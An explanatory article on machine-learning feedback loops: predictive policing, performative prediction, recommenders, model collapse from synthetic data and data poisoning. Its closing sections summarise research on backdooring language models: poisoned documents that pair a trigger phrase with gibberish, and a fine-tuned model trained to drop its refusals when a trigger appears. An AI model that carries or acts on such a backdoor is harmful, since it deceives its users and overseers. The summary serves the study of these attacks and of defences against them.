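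Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) came closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to generate its boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that police had received with similar boxes that they had not.

Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30%, or about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, and did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. This contradicts the urn model, in which patrols have no effect on crime. For these offences, the loop can therefore correct itself, since patrols reduce the incidents that would bring officers back. Traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Officers find most traffic offences themselves, so a system trained on them would be more likely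 to reinforce its own choices.

Calls about gunfire, one of the inputs PredPol actually uses, rose by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase relative to the average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that officers may have called in shots they heard, or that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby. In either case, the patrols influenced reports that the urn model treats as independent of them. Jabri also found a racial disparity that the Los Angeles trial had not found. Arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people did not. The jurisdiction kept no data on where its officers went, so these are the effects of sending officers a box, whether or not they patrolled it.

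Simulations can run for longer than field studies and can include crimes that no officer recorded, but their results depend on the assumptions and the city. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in eight settings, with different numbers of officers, types of crime and rates of reporting. Both PredPol and simpler "hot spot" methods, which map the density of past crime, developed feedback loops. PredPol gave the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings, but Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster and might overtake that of the alternatives in a longer run. In some settings patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

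The direction of a loop therefore depends on local records and on the kind of crime. Baumann cites a 2021 investigation that found PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That pattern could come from a feedback loop, bias in the original records or real differences in reported crime, and researchers cannot separate these causes using a map of the predictions. They would need to follow a deployed system for years and compare its records with an independent measure, such as a survey of victims, which none of these studies did.

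### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, the system's decisions affect which crimes police see but not how many crimes people commit. Many predictions also change the outcome itself. If a navigation app reports light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would defeat themselves by changing what people do. In the 1950s Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

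Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea to machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution $D$. They replaced it with $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results when an organisation deploys a model with weights $\theta$. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best possible fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

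$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, L(\theta; z)$$

Here $z$ is a data point, made up of an input and its label, and $L$ is the loss. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model.

Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model: if the weights change by some amount, the distribution of the data shifts by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. (The measure of the shift is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.) The second quantity, $\gamma$, is a lower limit on how steeply the loss curves upwards around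 its minimum. The third, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

A change in the weights shifts the data by up to $\varepsilon$ times that change, which alters the slope of the loss by up to $\varepsilon\beta$ times the original change. The more sharply the loss curves, the less its minimum moves in response, so the new weights move by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the original change. If this ratio is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable point, and after $k$ rounds the remaining distance is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^k$ times the initial distance. The ratio is a more precise version of the factor $r$ by which an update multiplies an error.

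Suppose a lender charges more interest when its model predicts a higher risk, and the higher payments push some borrowers into default. Without the model, 8% would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and with squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta = 1$. The first model predicts 8%, and 12% of borrowers default. The second predicts 12%, and 14% default. Further retraining brings the prediction to 16%, where it stays. The prediction then matches the data exactly, even though the lender's predictions caused half of the defaults. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, the prediction would keep rising until it hit a ceiling.

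A stable model need not be the best one, even by the lender's own measure of accuracy. At the stable point, the mean squared error is about 0.13. If the lender predicted zero risk for everyone and set its interest rates accordingly, the error would be only 0.08, because fewer people would default and the outcomes would be easier to predict. When a predictor reduces its error by changing people's behaviour, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it *steering*, as opposed to learning. Here steering would benefit the borrowers, but a platform could also improve its predictions by narrowing its users' tastes.

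A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement, as it was with the intensive-care models. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) found conditions under which the measured error shrinks towards zero as predictions mix with the data for the next round.

Convergence is guaranteed only if all the theorem's conditions hold. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex in the model's weights, which is not generally true of neural networks. The basic version also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whereas real people may respond slowly or change their minds. Field evidence is scarce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that an organisation can observe only the shift in data caused by the model it deployed, and that borrowers may take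 years to change their finances before they reapply. Most experiments therefore use partly synthetic data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another review, found that researchers had tested many proposed remedies only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

### Recommenders, and loops that reduce bias

A recommender system can influence what people see, what they like and whether they stay on the platform. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) simulates these effects one at a time. The simulated platform has 1,000 users in two groups and decides whether to recommend an item to each user. It predicts each user's interest from past clicks, shows the item if the prediction is above 50%, and retrains after each round. In most of the simulations, the first group is more interested in the item on average.

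| What the recommendation changes | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Who stays on the platform | The less interested group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| What users like | Interests polarise and the gap between the groups grows |
| Whether users click, regardless of their interest | Predicted interest ends up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
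| Which users supply new training data | Predictions soon become accurate for the more interested group, but much later for the other |
| The record of users' past clicks | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappears |

These results follow from rules that Pagan and colleagues chose. Interests polarise, for example, because the simulated users lose interest in anything the platform does not show them. The simulations therefore show what each mechanism could do, but not how strong it is on a real platform. Several mechanisms can also operate together. For example, if a voice assistant works badly for people with foreign accents, some of them stop using it. The developer then receives fewer recordings of those accents, and the next version may serve these users even worse.

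The last row of the table shows a loop that reduces bias. At first, the platform underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on average, although both groups liked the item equally. Each new click added accurate information to the users' records, and the error faded. Patrols' effect on burglary is self-correcting in a different way, because a high prediction leads to fewer incidents in the data used for the next one. Chouldechova and Roth give a slower example from college admissions. Lowering the bar for a disadvantaged group may raise its average qualifications over time, because more children grow up with educated parents and more students see a reason to prepare.

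Whether a loop corrects or reinforces an error depends largely on what the new data measure. The platform's data measured users' real interest. If the recommendation itself causes clicks, as in the third row, more data only increase the model's confidence in a distorted estimate of that interest.

### Exploration and its price

A direct remedy for selective observation is to make some decisions against the model's advice to see what happens. Statisticians call this exploration. A recommender can show a few items at random, a police force can send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, and a lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Exploration also makes the urn correction more reliable, because every case has a known chance of entering the data. If the lender approves one in ten of these applicants, each of their repayment records can be weighted to represent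 ten such applicants.

In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, some exploration happened by accident. Random variation in past clicks occasionally lifted members of the less interested group above the threshold, and the resulting data eventually corrected the predictions for the whole group. Deliberate exploration can correct predictions sooner, but it costs money and can hurt people.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default, so it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. Its model predicts a 20% default rate for a certain group. If the model is right, each trial loan to this group loses $1,000 on average. If the true rate is 8%, each loan earns $200 on average, and the lender has been turning away profitable loans. A trial of 100 loans would usually be enough to tell 8% from 20%, but not from the break-even rate of 10%. To bring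 the standard error down to one percentage point, the lender would need about 740 loans, at an expected loss of $740,000 if the model is right.

A bad guess does much less harm on a video site, where viewers can skip a random clip they dislike. In medicine or criminal justice, it may leave an illness untreated or lead to a new victim. Chouldechova and Roth ask what happens if doctors consider it immoral to give any patient a treatment they believe to be inferior. Learning slows down, and the delay may itself be unfair to the patients doctors know least about.

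A lender that makes experimental loans to gather data would learn most from applicants it has seldom approved, so these loans would go mainly to groups that the old model excluded. Borrowers who repay gain access to credit, and their records help later applicants like them, but those who default are left with debts and a damaged credit history, partly because the lender wanted the data.

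## What happens when models train on the output of models?

In the loops described so far, systems influenced their future data through people. Police recorded crimes where a system sent them, and borrowers defaulted under interest rates a system set. A model can also produce the data itself, for example when people post photographs it has tagged and a developer later collects them. Such synthetic data, produced by a model rather than by people or measurement, may carry over the model's biases and may lack rare cases that it seldom or never produced.

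### How far can bias grow?

*Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, gives a limit. A developer starts with human-labelled examples. In each round, people add $m$ new labelled examples, the current model labels another $k$, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Let $\delta$ be the one-round error, the most by which a model's predictions can be more skewed than its training data. However many rounds follow, the predictions will differ from the human labels by at most

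$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Suppose the excess skew in the predictions has settled at $x$ points. The human labels have no excess, so the new data have an excess of $\frac{k}{m+k}x$. Training adds at most $\delta$, so at the limit $x = \frac{k}{m+k}x + \delta$, which can be solved for $x$. With an error of 2 points and 20 human labels in every 100, the excess can reach 10 points. With 50 human labels in every 100, it can reach only 4 points, and with no human labels, it has no limit.

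The result assumes that people keep labelling the same kinds of examples in the same way, and that $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset. It also uses the human labels as the standard, so any bias in them is additional to what the result covers.

The size of $\delta$ depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Always choosing the likeliest label exaggerates a skew, while sampling labels in their original proportions preserves it but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of women who work in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, who look the same in the pictures. If a classifier that always answers "nurse" supplies 80% of the new labels, the proportion of nurses in the data rises from 67% towards 93%. If the classifier samples its labels instead, the proportion stays at 67%.

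Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit in three experiments. In the first, they retrained an image classifier 90 times using a large set of small images, half of which showed dogs. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. This classifier always picks the most likely label, but networks that fit their training data very closely tend to reproduce the proportions of labels in that data when cases are uncertain, so they behave much like samplers.

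The second experiment used visual role-labelling, in activities where about 70% of the people pictured were women. The first model labelled 90% of them as women. This 20-point error makes the limit useless, since five times 20 is 100. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from models and 95% when half did. For activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted further towards men. Most of the added bias came from the first round of training, and feedback then pushed the predictions close to 100%.

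In the third experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences taken from the web, and its completions made up 80% of the new data. When the model sampled its words from the likely candidates, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a rough measure of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, a method that looks for the single most likely continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That was above the limit Taori and Hashimoto had predicted from the first model's error.

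Toxicity, by contrast, fell. A classifier flagged 23% of the human text as toxic but only 14.5% of the first model's completions. Under beam search the figure fell further, to 11.5%, so the loop amplified a departure from the data, though one that many developers would welcome. Training for five times as long made beam search much more stable but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

### Model collapse

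Training on model output can bias the balance between kinds of output, and it can also make some kinds disappear. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. In early model collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, they produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

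Sampling alone can eliminate rare topics from a model's output. Suppose a topic appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that a batch contains no document on the topic is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that perfectly copies the frequencies in its data will never write about the topic, and no later generation can recover it.

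The same loss affects a bell curve. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and fit a new normal distribution to them by taking their average and their mean squared distance from that average. The sample's own average lies closer to its points than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is slightly too small. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note for the first fit, its expected value is

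$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

If each generation draws its sample only from the previous fit, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor every time. With 100 samples per generation, it falls by 1% at each step, leaving $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original after 100 generations. With 10,000 samples, about 99% would remain, so the loss depends on the number of generations relative to the sample size. The centre of the curve also drifts, because the errors in each generation's average accumulate.

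Statisticians routinely correct the shrinkage by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the expected variance constant, yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves a net loss of 1%, and such losses accumulate. In a typical run with 100 samples per generation, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

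Large networks have further sources of error. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may miss the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on encyclopedia text produced by the previous generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but performance fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

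The models in this test generated their text with beam search, which amplified repetition in the GPT-2 experiment. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from beam search rather than from retraining itself. But penalising repeated phrases did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

These results describe what happens when a developer discards all or nearly all of the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that real datasets grow, because older human text stays on the web as machine-written text is added. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the stories with the latest model's output or adding that output to the collection. Replacement made the models steadily worse at predicting the original stories, and making the replacement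 dataset bigger each time slowed the decline but did not stop it. When the output was added instead, the models stayed as good or improved slightly.

A generator of molecular shapes gave similar results. In a generator of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without ending it. The error still crept up, and the later faces kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. That pattern resembles early collapse. (The "original" stories in the language test were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that models preserved their starting data, not human writing.)

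The mathematics of the simplest case explains why accumulation helps. Suppose each model only estimates an average. The first batch of data is human, and each later batch consists of numbers scattered around the latest estimate. After round $t$, the new estimate $Y_t$ is the average of everything collected so far. The new batch makes up $1/t$ of the data and its mean equals the old estimate plus a random error $U_t$, so

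$$Y_t = Y_{t-1} + \frac{U_t}{t}$$

If data accumulate across rounds and each batch has an error variance of 1, round $t$ adds $1/t^2$ to the variance of the estimate. The total is $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. If each new batch replaces the earlier data, every round adds 1 and the total grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved similar results for linear regression.

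Bounding the error is a modest achievement. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that a developer who ignored all the synthetic batches and kept the first estimate would have a variance of 1, which is better than 1.64. Accumulation prevents most of the harm from worthless data, but the data is useful only if it includes new information from outside. Amin and colleagues therefore include a fixed share of human data in each new batch, without telling the learner which items are human. The table applies their formula and the same reasoning to several ways of handling the data.

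| Training data for each new model | Error variance after 100 rounds (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, same amount each time | 100 |
| Only the latest model's output, with the amount growing each round | 5.2 |
| A new batch with 10% human data, all older data discarded | 5.3 |
| All older data plus a batch of model output | 1.6 |
| All older data plus a batch with 10% human data | 0.78 |
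| All older data plus a batch with 50% human data | 0.06 |
| All older data plus a batch of human data only | 0.01 |

Keeping old data and adding new human data both matter, and doing both makes the error shrink instead of grow. Being unable to tell human data from model output makes the error larger. If the developer in the fifth row of the table could identify the human items and delete the rest, they would lose about nine-tenths of the data, but the variance would be about 0.09 instead of 0.78.

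### Why theorists disagree

Some researchers are more pessimistic. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models are more likely to amplify it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough, and argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. Turgeman and Tirer, by contrast, proved that any fixed proportion of real data above zero eventually leads to the right answer, even if nobody can tell which items came from humans.

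The difference depends partly on whether the error in the synthetic data persists. If 1% of the answers in a poll come from a fixed program that overstates support for a policy by 10 points, the result will be 0.1 points too high, however many people take part. The random error falls to about the same size at 250,000 answers, and beyond that a larger poll with the same mixture is little more accurate. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the synthetic data come from the latest estimate, so they improve along with it and their error fades. Real systems may fall between these two cases. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a common type of image generator trained on a mixture of fresh and synthetic data, and found that truncation, one of four sources of error, was enough by itself to make the models drift further and further from the real data.

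Turgeman and Tirer's condition also requires keeping the old data. It uses the product of each new batch's human share and that batch's weight in the whole collection. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the weight of batch $t$ is about $1/t$. A constant human share of 1% meets the condition because $\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \dots$ grows without limit. A share that shrinks slowly enough also meets it, but one that shrinks like $1/t$ does not.

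Convergence can be extremely slow, however. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, extended the analysis from bell curves to a broad class of models. If a model trained on human data alone would reduce its error in proportion to $t^{-p}$ after $t$ rounds, and the human share of the new data is $c$, the error under contamination falls at least as fast as

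$$t^{-\min(p,\,c)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p=c$. For estimating an average, $p$ is one half. Halving the error then takes four times as many rounds if most of the new data are human. At a human share of 20% it takes about 32 times as many, and at 10% about 1,000 times. Turgeman and Tirer showed that for averages this slowdown is real and not just a weakness of the proof. A developer with 10% human data can therefore be safe from collapse in theory and make almost no progress in practice.

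Results can be worse in classification. Amin and colleagues describe a kind of example so rare that the first dataset happens to contain none. The first model guesses the wrong label and repeats it in all the labels it supplies, while people supply the right one. Ordinary training learns whichever label is more common. If 80% of the new labels come from models, there is a 60% chance that the wrong label never loses its lead. At 55% the chance is 10%, and at 50% or below, the human labels eventually catch up.

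The same paper proves that an algorithm can overcome this problem at any level of contamination below 100% by learning from labels that disagree with the previous model's predictions. Such a label cannot have come from that model, so it must be human. The proof assumes that human labels contain no mistakes and that the algorithm is given the contamination rate. Where people make mistakes or other companies' models also supply labels, a disagreement is much weaker evidence of who wrote the label.

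More data may also fail to help if an earlier step has discarded information. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied systems that choose a few relevant variables before fitting a model, as biologists do with thousands of genes. In a dataset of 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements, when successive models supplied the labels, the selection drifted away from the genes that would have been chosen using real labels. Refitting with real labels could not fully repair the predictions, because the missing genes were no longer available.

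Researchers define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded error as success. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The fourth row of the table looks good by the first standard, since 1.6 is close to 1, but its error is about 160 times that in the last row.

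Experiments with small models support the milder view, provided that training keeps including fresh human data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. With no human text, its output lost nearly all its variety and its predictions of real text got steadily worse. With 10% human text in each round, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving. Fifty rounds of fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles cannot show whether rare knowledge would survive many generations of pretraining on the web.

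### When models learn from one another

Most of this theory describes a single model trained on its own output. In practice, a developer may train on text from several companies' models, which have themselves learned from other models. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Natural data and models that no longer change are stable sources. A group of models that learn only from one another, with no path from a stable source, will drift without limit.

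When a closed group of models collapses, any model that trains on its output, directly or through other models, collapses too. In one example, a model trains on natural data and on the output of one member of a closed group of three. It collapses even if most of its training data are natural, because a small fixed share of an error that grows without limit also grows without limit. A model can train entirely on synthetic text and remain sound if that text traces back only to stable sources.

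The results are proved for statistical models much simpler than today's language models, and they concern what happens after very many rounds. In the general framework, each model also learns only from the latest batches its sources send. But the results account for where the synthetic data comes from, which a single percentage of human data leaves out. To use them, a developer needs records of which models produced the data and what those models learned from.

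### Checking synthetic data before using it

Outside information can come from automatic checks as well as from human text. For example, a program can run code that a model has written, and a calculator can check its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues cite work by Feng and others showing that good enough verification of synthetic data can limit collapse. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted solutions will be right, so the next model can train on a more accurate set of solutions than the first model produced.

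Verification can narrow the data in another way. If half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones but only 20% of the hard ones, then even with a perfect checker only 18% of the solutions kept are for hard problems. After several rounds of this, hard cases may become as scarce as the tails in model collapse. A developer can counter this by letting the model try hard problems more often, or by fixing the proportion of easy and hard problems in the data in advance.

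Developers now use synthetic data on a very large scale. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) write in *NeMo Data Designer*, a report on software from the chip company NVIDIA, that model-made rewordings of web pages commonly add tens of billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to pretraining. After pretraining, developers teach models new behaviour with synthetic instructions, preferences, worked-out reasoning, and records of agents searching the web or using tools. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron models partly on such data.

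This practice differs from the collapse experiments in ways that matter in the theory. Reworded pages start from existing text, so they bring in information the model did not invent. NVIDIA's software lets a developer set the mix of topics and styles directly, check code and answers, and reject records that fail. Greco and colleagues also cite large experiments in which reworded text reduced the training data needed to reach a given loss, but only when mixed with natural text.

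Meanwhile, generative models have continued to improve dramatically, as Turgeman and Tirer note. This is strong evidence that training on model output does not always ruin a model. It is much weaker evidence that uncontrolled contamination is harmless, because text from the open web has usually passed none of these checks and carries no label. A judge that is itself a language model may also miss the same errors as the model it checks. Average performance can also improve while a model gets worse at rare languages, unusual facts or small groups of people.

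### What happens to minority groups?

Even a copying process with no preference for any group can eliminate a minority. Shumailov and colleagues' analysis of rare cases implies that, if each generation trains only on a sample from the last, one category eventually takes over, with a probability equal to its original share. A group that makes up 10% of the data therefore disappears in nine runs out of ten and replaces all the others in the tenth. Its average share across all runs stays at 10%, but a society that relies on one family of models experiences the outcome of only one run.

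Wyllie and colleagues concluded in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with short biographies of people in 28 professions. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies written by people. In each of five further rounds, they had the model write new biographies and then continued training it on them. They tested the model by giving it real biographies, asking it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, and comparing its accuracy for men and women.

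In one version, the model received the first 30 tokens of each human biography and wrote the rest. The score for the gap between men and women, where zero means no difference, rose from 13.2 to 19.4. On another test of social bias, the model's score doubled. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, which might have reassured a developer, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict text like its own.

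They conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But from the second round on, the MMLU score also fell, from 42% to 32% by the end, which would have warned a developer who tracked it. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds and then returned almost to its starting level, while the MMLU score dropped to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The smaller gap at the end may therefore reflect a general loss of ability more than fairer treatment. A third measure, how often the model preferred stereotyped sentences, showed no steady trend in either version.

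Adding human data protects minority groups only if the data represent them. Wang and colleagues proved that when the fresh human data have a constant bias, recursive training converges to the biased distribution. If the bias in new human data shrinks over time, later models can recover from a biased start. The speed of recovery depends on whichever limits it most: the model's own rate of learning, the human share of the data, or the rate at which data collectors correct the bias.

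## How does data poisoning work, and how much does it take?

Data poisoning is always deliberate, unlike biased records, feedback loops and model collapse. Attackers can choose the most damaging examples, so a small number of them may do as much harm as a far larger number of accidental errors.

### Aims and means

Attackers want different things from the trained model. The table shows four aims, using a company's spam filter as the example.

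| Aim | Example | What a test of overall accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | The filter blocks so much legitimate mail that staff turn it off | A clear drop |
| One targeted error | The filter blocks every message from one supplier | Almost no change |
| A backdoor | The filter lets through any message that contains a certain odd phrase, the trigger | No change, unless the test messages contain the phrase |
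| Unfairness towards a group | The filter blocks far more legitimate mail from people writing in a second language | A small drop, if the group is small |

Attackers also differ in what they control. Some can change only the labels, like the spammers who marked junk as "not spam" in Gmail. Others can edit existing content, such as a reference article that a developer will later collect. Many can only add examples, such as web pages that may end up in a language model's pretraining data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes poisoning among the attacks that use data to change a model, as opposed to those that use a model to reveal private data. Poisoning can also help with the second kind of attack by making it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training set.

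The SpamBayes experiments were among the earliest of this kind. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that an attacker could calculate which added examples would do the most damage to a support vector machine, a type of classifier whose boundary between two classes depends mainly on the examples closest to it. Later researchers turned to neural networks and, from about 2020, to language models.

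### Ten false readings in a thousand

A simple average shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose a sensor produces 1,000 readings centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker replaces ten of them with the value 100. The mean moves to about 1, while the median (the middle reading) moves only to about 0.01.

If the attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings and sets each to the value $v$, the mean moves by about $\varepsilon v$, so a large value can make up for a small share. But to move the median to 1, the attacker would have to control about 41% of the readings, however extreme the false values were. More clean data also protects the mean, because the same ten readings among 10,000 would move it by only 0.1.

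The mean is the number with the smallest average squared error, and the median is the number with the smallest average absolute error. The choice of loss function in training similarly affects how far an extreme example can pull a model. But methods that resist extreme examples also discount real ones. If ten patients in 1,000 really do have a reading of 100, the median barely reflects them.

### Poisoning that looks like bias

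An attacker can make a model unfair while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose one loan applicant in ten belongs to a minority, and poisoning raises the model's error rate for this group from 10% to 30%. The overall error rate rises by only two percentage points, which the lender might attribute to a change in the economy.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, studied such attacks on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. They proved that with enough poisoned records, the classifier ignores everything except a person's group. It approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, so the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds reach their maximum of 1. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of poisoned records. The model must also receive each person's group as an input, which the health algorithm,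 for example, did not. In experiments with limited poison, on several standard datasets and four types of model, their attack often caused much more unfairness than earlier methods, with similar or slightly lower accuracy.

If one group nearly always has the worse outcome in a lender's records, the cause may be an attacker or past discrimination in lending. Comparing error rates between groups would reveal the harm in either case, but to find the cause, the lender would need to know where the records came from and who had changed them.

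### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, regardless of the size of the dataset.

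The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

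The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They had the models continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of 50 was enough to indicate clearly degraded text.

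With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

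Poisoning with 100 documents failed because the backdoor appears only after a model has seen a certain number of them. Charts published by the AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The effect then grew steeply and was close to full strength by 200 to 300. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250. A run with 100 documents therefore ended before the change began. The timing in the larger runs fits this explanation. The two largest models began to change about a quarter of the way through training with 500 poisoned documents in the data, and a little after halfway with 250. In both cases, they had seen around 125 to 150 poisoned documents by then. The exact minimum is unknown because the researchers tried only three totals.

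Souly and colleagues also trained an existing model, Pythia, further to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Poisoning was less efficient when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

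Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

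### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The models in the pretraining study were small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for more complex or harmful behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. The study also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. And an attacker would have to poison more than 250 web pages to get 250 into the final data, because only some of them would be included. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) takes this into account.

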